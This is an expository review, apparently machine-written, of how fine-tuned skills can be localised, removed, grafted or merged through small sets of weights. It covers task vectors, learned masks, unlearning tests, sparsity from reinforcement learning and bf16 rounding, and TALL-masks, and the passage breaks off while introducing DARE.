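# Removing, transferring and editing fine-tuned skills through small sets of weights, without the original training data

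## Task vectors, masks and what "without the training data" means

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts these weights. Language models and many image models are trained in two stages. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large, general collection of text or pictures. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of a particular task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at any stage. A skill here means the ability to do the task that the fine-tuning examples taught.

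Fine-tuning usually changes most of a model's weights by small amounts, but in some models a tiny fraction of those changes is enough to reproduce the new skill. Someone who found that fraction might be able to remove the skill, transfer it to another model or edit it, without retraining and without the original training data. Whether this works is partly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "removing a skill" means and what someone can still use "without the training data". Researchers use both phrases loosely.

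### Weights, task vectors and masks

Write θ_pre for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. The two lists have the same length and the same order, so one can subtract the first from the second, number by number. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the result a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding a task vector τ, scaled by a factor λ, to any model θ of the same architecture gives θ_new = θ + λτ. Adding it to θ_pre with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Subtracting a scaled task vector to try to weaken the skill is called negation.

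A mask, written γ, is another list of the same length that contains only zeros and ones. A one selects the weight in that position, and the selected weights form a region. Multiplying γ and τ position by position (γ ⊙ τ) keeps the changes inside the region and sets all the others to zero. Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of a region into the pretrained model, which gives θ_pre + γ ⊙ τ. The reverse operation resets the region in the fine-tuned model to its pretrained values and leaves the other weights unchanged, which gives θ_ft − γ ⊙ τ.

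Suppose fine-tuning turns a model with three weights, θ_pre = (0.5, −1.2, 0.3), into θ_ft = (0.6, −1.2, 0.9). The task vector is (0.1, 0, 0.6). With the mask (0, 0, 1), grafting produces (0.5, −1.2, 0.9), and the opposite move, which resets the third weight of θ_ft to its pretrained value, produces (0.6, −1.2, 0.3). Real cases differ mainly in scale. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) uses RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, and masks that select fewer than 8,500 of them.

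### What counts as removal

Machine unlearning tries to remove some of what a trained model has learned. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the standard definition of success. A learning algorithm A trains on a dataset S, and someone later asks to delete a subset U, the forget set. The target is A(S \ U), the model that A would have produced from the remaining examples. An unlearning procedure succeeds to the degree that its output is statistically hard to distinguish from that target.

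The definition concerns data, but a person who wants a skill gone may care more about what the model can do. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts "gold standard", the usual description of retraining, in quotation marks for this reason. In its example, a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him, because it generalises from everything else it saw. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, separates facts, tendencies and skills as things one might want a model to lack. A comment below that post points out that a model could learn to conduct cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks, in which case there is no single training example to delete. When a skill came from a known fine-tuning set, removing the data's influence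 and removing the skill are much closer aims, since the forget set is that fine-tuning set.

A model can also fail at a task while still holding what it needs to do it. Suppression stops a skill from showing in the outputs, while erasure removes the underlying information, so that a little training does not quickly bring the skill back. To look for this difference, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, took an image model pretrained on a large picture collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and applied twelve unlearning methods to the class "bird". After RandomLabel, the model recognised no birds, but accuracy rose to 100% when they wrote the original model's bird features back into a middle layer. After EU-K, which resets whole layers, the same treatment recovered nothing.

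The treatment moves each feature ten times as far as needed to match the original model. A high score therefore shows that the later layers can still read the features, but it is weaker evidence that the unlearned model still produces them unaided. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a more conclusive test. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. For information from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning.

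*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers an explanation of why outputs can mislead. The decoder, the last stage of the model, affects how much of a sensitive fact shows in the output, but how much survives in the hidden states depends only on the earlier layers. An edit can therefore keep the fact out of the output while removing little of it from the hidden states.

A good general-purpose network learns many new things quickly, so quick recovery doesn't prove that knowledge was left over either. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) controlled for this in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. They tried to revive a deleted image class by adjusting only the classifier's final layer on synthetic points, then ran the same procedure on a model retrained without the class. The evidence about erasure is how much easier the class is to revive in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. Several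 unlearning methods left the class easy to revive, but only some of them left it easier to revive than in the retrained model.

### Four levels of data access

Methods described as working without the training data differ a good deal in what they require. Most fall into one of four levels.

| Level | What the person has besides the model to be edited |
| --- | --- |
| Weights only | At least one more checkpoint, such as θ_pre, and no examples of any kind |
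| Substitute data | Examples of the skill or fault that were not in the model's training set |
| Forget set | The original examples whose influence should go |
| Forget and retain sets | Those examples, and also examples on which behaviour should stay the same |

Most unlearning research works at the last level. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all current approaches assume access to some or all of the retained data. Their method doesn't need the retained data, but it still uses the forget set. For a linear classifier, the usual unlearning step requires the curvature of the loss on the retained data. They estimate that curvature from the forget set, assuming that a small adjustment to the weights changes the loss on both sets by about the same amount.

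So "source-free" in that paper means having only the forget set. Dehghani and colleagues use the same term for having only the released model, without even a second checkpoint. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a surrogate dataset in place of the original and adds noise according to how much the two differ. These nearly identical labels cover three different requirements, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a method needs.

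Methods that don't use the original training data can still need other data. Ilharco and colleagues point out that people can reuse public fine-tuned models without access to the training data, which is true of the subtraction itself. But Ilharco and colleagues used held-out validation examples to choose the scaling factor λ and to pick the best of the task vectors they tried from 427 public checkpoints. Panigrahi and colleagues found their masks by minimising the loss on the task, which takes labelled examples of it. Even when a procedure edits with weights alone, its user needs test examples to check the result.

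Having less data can make the exact goal unreachable. Radić and colleagues prove this for what they call forget-only unlearning, where the procedure receives only one trained model and the forget set. Their simplest case is a learner that stores only the leftmost positive point in its data. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9 and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the same model, 3. If the point 3 is deleted, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. The unlearning procedure receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it cannot match retraining in both.

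It is unclear how far this result applies to large networks. The worked examples in Radić and colleagues are thresholds, medians and linear classifiers, the guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, and the result does not apply to a learner that memorises all its data. The way to get around the result, using extra information, does carry over. Their setting rules out earlier checkpoints, but the weights-only level provides one.

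### Why the data may be missing

Some model owners no longer have the training data. Storing it costs money, and privacy law or a promise to customers may require a company to delete records after use. A licence may also allow training on a dataset but not keeping or sharing it.

More often, probably, the person never had the data, because someone else made the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, but not necessarily its training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the pretraining documentation for 41 model releases. Of the 27 that were open-weight only, one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets and none met the criterion for replicable data. All 14 fully open releases met the replicable-data criterion. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads on the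 sharing platform Hugging Face that went to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### The easy case and the hard ones

If a model learned a single unwanted skill in fine-tuning and its pretrained checkpoint still exists, loading that checkpoint removes the skill. Subtracting the whole task vector gives the same weights, since θ_ft − τ = θ_pre. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as this subtraction and proves, for the network it studies, that the result does worse on the task than the fine-tuned model, which is the same as proving that fine-tuning helped. Ilharco and colleagues use the word for a stronger operation, which starts from the pretrained model and moves its weights further away from the skill. Restoring the checkpoint also meets the strict definition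 of unlearning, provided the fine-tuning examples were not in the pretraining data as well, because θ_pre is then the model trained without the forget set.

A skill that has been removed may still be easy to relearn. Pretrained models can pick up many skills with little training. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to 90.5% accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews with 64 training examples per class, against 92.3% with 4,096. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* collects evidence that, more generally, fine-tuning resembles a "thin wrapper" around mechanisms that pretraining had already built. If a test of erasure required that a skill not appear after brief training, even the original pretrained model would fail it. It is more sensible to require that an edited model relearn the skill no faster than a model that never had the fine-tuning.

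The problem becomes real in three situations. In the first, one model holds several skills. A company may have fine-tuned it on customer service, translation and a third skill that it now wants to remove. Going back to θ_pre would lose all three. The company instead needs θ_ft − γ ⊙ τ, where the mask γ covers the unwanted skill and spares the others. Whether such a mask exists depends on how far the skills occupy separate weights.

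Sometimes the earlier checkpoint is missing. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of developers who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models. A user who gets a model from one of these developers may have the final weights but no reliable record of the previous step. Without θ_pre there is no τ to mask or subtract, so the user has to build a substitute, which generally means finding examples of the skill.

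The hardest case is a skill that came from pretraining, because no earlier checkpoint lacks it. Jang and colleagues' comparison included a model retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without any bird pictures. It recognised no birds, but when they put the original bird features back, its accuracy was between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. The pretraining data had presumably taught it most of what there is to know about birds. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on knowledge added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Much of the research on small regions uses fine-tuned skills, so this limitation applies to it directly.

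### Where the question came from

Panigrahi and colleagues introduced the term skill localisation in 2023 for finding where in a model a newly learned skill resides. They mainly found that grafting about 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. In their conclusion they hoped that the method might "give applications to unlearning and federated learning" (the latter means training one model across many separate holders of data). They tested accuracy, the reliability of the model's stated confidence, transfer to new datasets and learning several tasks together or in sequence, but not unlearning. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, from about the same time, mentions much research on editing facts and tendencies but little on editing skills.

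A successful graft shows that a region is sufficient, since adding its few thousand changes to the pretrained model produces the skill. Removal requires that the region be necessary, so that undoing those changes in the fine-tuned model makes the skill disappear, and grafting does not show this. Fine-tuning altered millions of other weights too, and if those changes can produce the skill by themselves, resetting the region will accomplish little. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model unlearning, holds that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters.

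## Learning a small mask that reproduces a fine-tuned skill

The hard part of grafting is finding a small mask that works, because a model with 100 million weights has far too many possible masks to try one by one. Panigrahi and colleagues instead learn the mask in a short training run that keeps all the model's weights fixed.

### How the search works

The aim is to find the mask γ that minimises

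L(θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)), with at most s ones in γ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the grafted model does on labelled examples of the task, and s is the largest size allowed for the region.

Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each trainable number would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. A mask entry that must be zero or one can't be adjusted slightly. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore give every weight a real number S_i and pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose output is always between 0 and 1, so a weight can be partway between its pretrained and fine-tuned values during the search.

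The search starts from a guess, γ_base, which marks the weights that fine-tuning moved furthest. In the main experiments this was the top 0.001%, or several hundred weights. The working mask is

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

At the start every σ(S_i) is close to zero, so γ is almost the same as the initial guess, γ_base. Raising S_i removes weight i from the region if the guess included it, and adds it if the guess left it out. The formula doesn't limit the region's size, but the search stops after 100 gradient steps, before the region has grown far beyond the guess.

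By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to S_i is the product of three numbers: the gradient with respect to weight i, the change fine-tuning made to that weight, and the slope of the sigmoid. A weight therefore enters the region quickly only if fine-tuning changed it a fair amount and the change helps with the task. The product is also tiny, because individual weights change very little and the sigmoid is almost flat where the search begins. That probably explains the learning rate of 10 million, compared with 0.01 or less for fine-tuning.

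He, Hu and colleagues (2024) simplify the method in *Localize-and-Stitch*. They drop the initial guess, set γ = σ(S), add a penalty proportional to the sum of the mask's entries, and round each entry to zero or one at the end. The penalty then controls the region's size, which no longer depends on when the search stops.

### What regions of 0.01% recovered

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on 13 text-classification tasks, including classifying sentiment and topic, detecting paraphrases, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. For each task they then learned a region of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500.

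On SST-2, the film-review task, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 92.3% and the graft's was 92.4%. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on all 12 tasks. With 64 per class, they fell slightly below that level on three of 13 tasks. The largest absolute drop was on TREC, which sorts questions by type, from 93.1% to 86.8%.

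A share of accuracy overstates what the learned mask achieved, though, because the pretrained model could already do part of some tasks. Comparing the mask with other regions of the same size gives a better idea. The Fisher column uses the weights with the highest Fisher information in the pretrained model, which are the ones its predictions are most sensitive to. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the paraphrase task QQP, which uses F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

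| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned region | Fisher region | Random region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

A graft of 8,500 random weights is almost the same as the pretrained model, so the last column shows roughly where each task started. Fine-tuning added about 37 points on QNLI, and the learned graft recovered 34 of them, or 91%, with one weight in ten thousand. It recovered 88% of the gain on QQP and all of it on SST-2. Enlarging the QNLI region a hundredfold, to 1% of the weights, raised accuracy only to 86.5%. Either the rest of the skill is spread thinly over many weights or the search is bad at finding it.

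The grafted model also makes partly different mistakes from the fine-tuned model, so the graft is not a compressed copy of it. On SST-2 the two had practically the same accuracy but gave the same answer on only 95.3% of test sentences, and on QNLI they agreed on 88.9%. Changing a few thousand weights was still enough to build a model about as good as the fine-tuned one.

The size of the region varied modestly with the setting. When Panigrahi and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 training examples per class, the grafts needed 0.03% of the weights. Grafts for GPT-2 small, a model that generates text, needed 0.05%. The selected weights lay mostly in the middle layers and in three kinds of component: the value weights of the attention mechanism (which determine what information one word passes to another), the first half of each feed-forward block, and the LayerNorm weights that rescale signals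 between blocks. At these sizes, choosing the weights that moved most during fine-tuning worked much worse than searching for the region, although the learned regions included many of the same weights.

### Confidence and unfamiliar data

Grafts were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned models, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. With grafting, it fell from 10.2% to 1.0% on QNLI and from 7.4% to 3.1% on SST-2. Changing only a few weights is not enough to produce this improvement. LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices, had an error of 8% to 9% on QNLI when its trainable weights numbered 0.05% to 0.1% of the model's total, while grafts of about that size had roughly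 2%.

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested the models on datasets they hadn't been fine-tuned on. On SNLI, the model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% and its graft scored 80.1%. The two tasks are related, but SNLI uses pairs of statements instead of questions and passages. A model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of phrases from news articles scored 77.6% on film reviews, and its graft scored 84.6%. When the new data was similar to the fine-tuning data, as with two sets of film reviews, grafting gave little or no benefit.

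They took these gains as a sign that grafting captures the "core" of a skill and leaves out quirks of the dataset. That may be right, but a graft also stays much closer to the pretrained model, which already handles varied text well, and this would explain some of the gains. Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting with interpolation, which moves every weight part of the way from its pretrained to its fine-tuned value without selecting a region. Grafting gave the better trade-off between old and new data for one pair of tasks, and interpolation did for another. Better performance on new data is therefore weak evidence that a region has isolated the core of a skill.

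### A region that can learn a skill may not hold it

Two older lines of research also found small sets of weights that seem to be enough for a task. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a trained network contains a much smaller one that can match it when retrained with all the other weights set to zero. The BitFit method fine-tunes only the biases, the constants that a network adds at each step, which make up about 0.1% of the weights.

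Grafting leaves the weights outside the region at their pretrained values and involves no retraining. When Panigrahi and colleagues instead set those weights to zero, also without retraining, even regions containing 90% of the model failed to capture any skill. A grafted model evidently relies mostly on the pretrained weights outside the graft, so a region of 8,500 weights contains only the adjustments that make the existing network act as a sentiment classifier.

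Training only the biases gives 87.8% on QNLI, practically as good as full fine-tuning. But copying the biases of a fully fine-tuned model into the pretrained one did not give a good graft, so ordinary fine-tuning does not put the skill in the biases, even though they can learn the task.

The gap between being able to learn a skill and already containing it is even wider in large models. *SliceFine* (2025) reports competitive accuracy on commonsense and mathematics tests after training a random 1% of the weights in each matrix, in models with 6 to 13 billion weights. If almost any region can learn a task, training a region successfully doesn't show that the skill was there beforehand. Grafting is a more demanding test because it uses the values that fine-tuning produced. In RoBERTa-base, random regions failed as grafts even at 1% of the weights, where QNLI accuracy stayed at 50.7%. Panigrahi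 and colleagues also retrained their learned regions from the pretrained starting point, which raised QNLI accuracy from 84.7% to 87.4%, but it is the graft that ties the region to the original fine-tuning.

### SGD, AdamW and the ℓ1 penalty

All of these single-task results come from models fine-tuned with SGD. Most people train language models with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. As a result, a weight with consistently tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

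When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on SST-2 and on QNLI, they found no sparse graft that performed well. Yet the two optimisers had reached similar accuracy as long as the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, stayed frozen. They did find good sparse grafts when they repeated the AdamW fine-tuning with an ℓ1 penalty added to the loss, equal to 0.001 times the total distance the weights had moved from their pretrained values.

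The penalty works because it adds the same amount to the loss for each unit of distance that any weight moves. Moving a weight therefore lowers the total loss only if the improvement is larger than the penalty, which is unlikely for a weight that contributes almost nothing. Without the penalty, little prevents AdamW from moving unimportant weights too.

The search did find sparse grafts in a model fine-tuned with AdamW on several tasks at once, without a penalty, and the grafts for different tasks overlapped little. Since the search can succeed on an AdamW model, this is evidence against the possibility that the other AdamW models contained small sufficient regions that it missed. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on many tasks leads a model to keep the skills separate, but they did not test this.

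Localisation can't be a property of the skill alone, because the same architecture learned the same task to about the same accuracy, yet whether a few thousand weights were enough to reproduce the skill depended on the optimiser. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit someone else's model. The penalty has to be applied during fine-tuning, and the model's developer most likely used AdamW without it.

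### Grafts in larger models

RoBERTa-base is small and old, and sorting sentences into a few classes is easy by present standards. Few studies have directly repeated the experiment on large generative models, and those that have use much bigger regions.

He and colleagues recovered about 99% of fine-tuned performance with 1% of the weights, a hundred times the share used in the original experiments. They tested RoBERTa-base and the image model CLIP. They also learned regions in three fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, and combined them in one model. The GPT2-XL evidence is limited. The version meant for general reasoning scored 27.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, so there was hardly any skill to localise. The combined model almost matched the science version on the science test (46.7% against 47.2%) but fell well behind the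 truthfulness version on the truthfulness test (38.8% against 48.8%).

A more demanding case is mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. *ReasonAny* (2026) ranks the weights by gradient size and adds the reasoning model's changes to the base model only for the weights at one end of the ranking. When it used the 10% of weights with the smallest gradients, the resulting model scored 83.18 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 70.79 for a smaller share. Performance collapsed when it used the weights with the largest gradients instead. The paper concludes that reasoning is stored mostly in the low-gradient weights.

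The collapse doesn't show that, because the model is most sensitive to weights with large gradients, and changing them without the accompanying changes elsewhere can break it regardless of where the skill is stored. The successful graft is better evidence, but at 10% it covers some 700 million weights, and performance dropped at smaller shares. That is far more than 0.01%, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, since ranking by gradient is a cruder way to choose a region than learning a mask.

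*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) grafts whole components to trace how language models retrieve newly learned facts. It finds that the model can gather the information when it processes the name of the first person or thing mentioned, or recall it at the last word before the answer. This suggests that removing a skill by disabling one of these routes may leave the other open.

In a related experiment, *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) discards a random fraction of the weight changes after training and measures the average score on six reasoning tests. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, discarding some of the changes had little effect on the score, and discarding a small fraction even raised it. If many different subsets of the changes are enough to preserve a skill, a region that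 is sufficient for the skill need not be necessary for it. After reinforcement learning, however, the score fell as more changes were discarded.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This training seemed to confine a skill to a small set of weights, with no need to search for them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning had changed at least 85%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

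When most weights have not changed at all, the rest form a sufficient graft by definition. But 5% to 30% of the weights is a large region, and the changes were spread across nearly every matrix in similar proportions. Reinforcement learning itself may not be the main cause of the sparsity. Supervised training on the model's own answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method often grouped with reinforcement learning left only about 7% unchanged when the examples were unlike the model's own outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that a primary reason for the sparsity is that the training data is close to what the model already does.

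The choice of optimiser also has a large effect on how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning and varied only the optimiser. AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, but their average scores on six tests were similar, at 55.6 and 55.8. They also tested AdamW's two ingredients separately. SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, made changes as sparse as plain SGD's. RMSProp, which rescales each weight's steps but has no momentum, changed about 14% of the weights. So the rescaling spreads the changes across more weights, which fits the grafting result from three years earlier.

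The 0.01% figure (800,000 weights) leaves out any change smaller than 0.00001. Small changes also matter, so the skill may not lie in those 800,000 weights alone.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Modern training often keeps two copies of a model. The optimiser updates a precise copy with 32 bits per weight, and a coarser copy in a 16-bit format called bf16 generates the text. Near a weight of size |w|, neighbouring bf16 values are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than about |w|/256. With a typical step of one millionth, a weight of 0.02 needs dozens of steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes.

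Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed per step, while the precise copy kept changing. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that less than 0.6% of the rounded weights changed per step in another small model. The number format alone can greatly affect this share. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), the first round of training changed 1.16% of the weights in bf16 and 9.21% in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing.

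One of Gao and Gao's experiments is close to a grafting test. On 64 logic puzzles, a single optimiser step raised the accuracy of a model without rounding from 17% to 84%, while the rounded model was still at 19% after three steps. Rounding acts here as a mask that keeps only the changes that are large relative to the weight being changed, and those changes barely improved accuracy. The improvement came from a vast number of changes too small to appear in the rounded model. A learned mask might have done better than this accidental one, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the few changes that survive rounding hold the skill.

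Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call the sparsity a "superficial artifact". Most of it vanished when they raised the learning rate so that more changes survived rounding. They also replaced the fixed cut-off of 0.00001 with a test that accounts for each weight's size, and found 53.8% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed cut-off on the same public model and got 77.4%.

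### Does the location belong to the skill?

Rounding doesn't explain why some weights change visibly and others don't. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained from the same checkpoint, using different algorithms and different data (mathematics, code or a mixture). For a typical matrix in one middle layer, they divided the number of weights that changed in both of two runs by the number that changed in either. This ratio averaged about 0.58, whereas it would have been roughly 0.44 if the positions had been independent. The changes fell in stripes along particular rows and columns. When they rotated the pretrained weights without changing the model's behaviour, the extra overlap disappeared.

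So the positions of the changed weights depend substantially on the pretrained model. A mathematics run and a coding run from the same checkpoint tend to change some of the same weights, so a list of changed weights is a poor guide to which ones hold the mathematical skill. The overlap is only moderate, though. In 2025 experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

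Two runs can change many of the same weights but change them in unrelated ways. Wu and colleagues took pairs of models trained from the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning for mathematics, and measured the angle between their task vectors in each layer. The vectors were almost perpendicular. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run reaches the same ability through a different shortcut.

These experiments suggest that a skill may not have a single location. The pretrained model affects which weights are likely to move, while the optimiser, the training data and chance affect how many move and in which direction. A mask learned by grafting is more specific than a list of changed weights, because the search keeps only changes that help with the task. But it still describes only one fine-tuned model. The positions that matter for sentiment in one checkpoint may not matter in another, even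 if both were trained on the same reviews.

### The data that a learned mask needs

Learning a mask avoids retraining the weights, but it still requires both checkpoints and labelled examples of the task. A few examples can be enough, and they don't have to be the original ones. He and colleagues used 64 labelled examples per class for most of their masks. They found that even 8 gave a better combined model than choosing the weights that had changed most, which takes no data but needed about 5% of the weights. For GPT2-XL, they learned the masks on public datasets that resembled the tests. Under the four levels of access, the method therefore works with substitute data. Such data is fairly easy to get for film reviews, but a user who suspects a skill and can't yet demonstrate it has no examples from which to compute a loss.

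## Selecting a region from weights alone and moving it to another model

A user with no examples of a skill may still have several checkpoints, and some methods choose a region by arithmetic on checkpoints alone. Without examples, these methods can't compute a loss to measure whether a change helps with the task. They select weights by a proxy, such as how far each weight moved during fine-tuning, or at random, which works better than one might expect.

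### Weights that moved furthest

The simplest rule ranks the weights by |τ_i|, the distance that fine-tuning moved them, and keeps the top few per cent. The ranking requires only two checkpoints, but He and colleagues used data to choose how many weights to keep. They settled on 5% after testing regions of different sizes on their language tasks and finding that 5% to 10% worked best. A user without examples can adopt the same figure but can't check that it suits another model.

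How far a weight moved during fine-tuning is only a rough guide to how useful it is, especially after training with AdamW, which moves unimportant weights too. The distance also doesn't show which skill the model was learning when the weight moved. A company that fine-tuned one model on three skills has a single task vector and a single ranking of weights, and the top 5% will probably include weights for all three skills. To tell the skills apart from weights alone, the company would need more checkpoints, ideally one for each skill.

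### Comparing task vectors with TALL-masks

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, make use of such a collection. They start from several models that share a pretrained checkpoint, each fine-tuned on a different task, and add up their task vectors:

τ_MTL = τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T

For each task t they then look for a mask γ_t that picks that task's changes back out of the sum, so that θ_pre + γ_t ⊙ τ_MTL comes as close as possible to the original fine-tuned model. They measure closeness by adding up the absolute differences, which means that each weight can be decided separately. Keeping the summed change at a weight leaves an error of |τ_MTL − τ_t|, and dropping it leaves an error of |τ_t|. The best mask therefore keeps a weight when dropping it would cost at least as much. Wang and colleagues add an adjustable threshold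 λ (unrelated to the scaling factor for task vectors) and call the method TALL-masks. It keeps weight i for task t when

|τ_t| ≥ λ |τ_MTL − τ_t|

A smaller λ selects more weights. Here is the rule at λ = 1 for two tasks and a model with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ_1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| τ_2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| τ_MTL | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Mask for task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
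| Mask for task 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With two tasks, τ_MTL − τ_1 is τ_2, so at λ = 1 the rule gives each weight to whichever task moved it further. The masks can then overlap only where the two distances are exactly equal, so the lack of overlap in the example doesn't show that the skills sit in different places. Two fine-tuning runs on the same film reviews, differing only in their random seed, would also get disjoint masks. At λ = 0.5 the masks in the example become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so both include the third weight.

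A task's mask also depends on which other models are in the sum. Suppose we add a third model with the task vector (0.9, 0, 0) to the example. The other tasks now move the first weight by 1.0 in total, more than the 0.9 of task 1, so at λ = 1 the mask for task 1 is empty, even though the first model and its skill have not changed. The masks are useful for separating a given set of models, but they do not reliably show where a skill is.

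### What TALL-masks recover

For separating models, the method works very well. Wang and colleagues tested it on versions of the image model CLIP that they had fine-tuned on 8, 14 or 20 classification tasks. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for the smallest version:

| Model | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Pretrained plus the scaled sum of task vectors | 70.8 | 65.4 | 60.6 |
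| Pretrained plus the masked sum for each task | 92.6 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Separately fine-tuned models | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |

With 20 tasks, the plain sum was hardly better than the pretrained model, but applying the masks to it recovered over 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy. For the language model T5-large, the masked models slightly beat the fine-tuned ones on a set of seven tasks and kept 96.2% of the fine-tuned accuracy on a set of eleven.

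The method also saves storage. Storing 20 fine-tuned models separately takes 640 bits per trainable weight, 32 for each model. The masked version takes 84 bits, made up of a 32-bit pretrained value, a 32-bit summed change and 20 mask bits. For the 20 CLIP models, this reduced the total from 57 to 8.2 gigabits (roughly 7.1 to 1.0 gigabytes).

Each mask produces a separate specialised model, so the user has to know which task an input belongs to before choosing a mask. The masks also contain a good deal of information about the fine-tuned models, since each mask stores one bit for every weight, computed from the task vector it helps to rebuild. High recovery therefore shows that the sum and the masks together preserve the models, but not that any skill needs only a few weights.

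Wang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose λ. For each task, they tried five values between 0.2 and 0.6 and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. In terms of the four levels of access, the rule itself requires only weights, but the reported results required labelled data for every task. All five values are below 1, so the masks behind these results could overlap.

### Dropping changes at random

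Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) select the region at random in *Language Models are Super Mario*. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one change in ten is kept, at ten times its original size.

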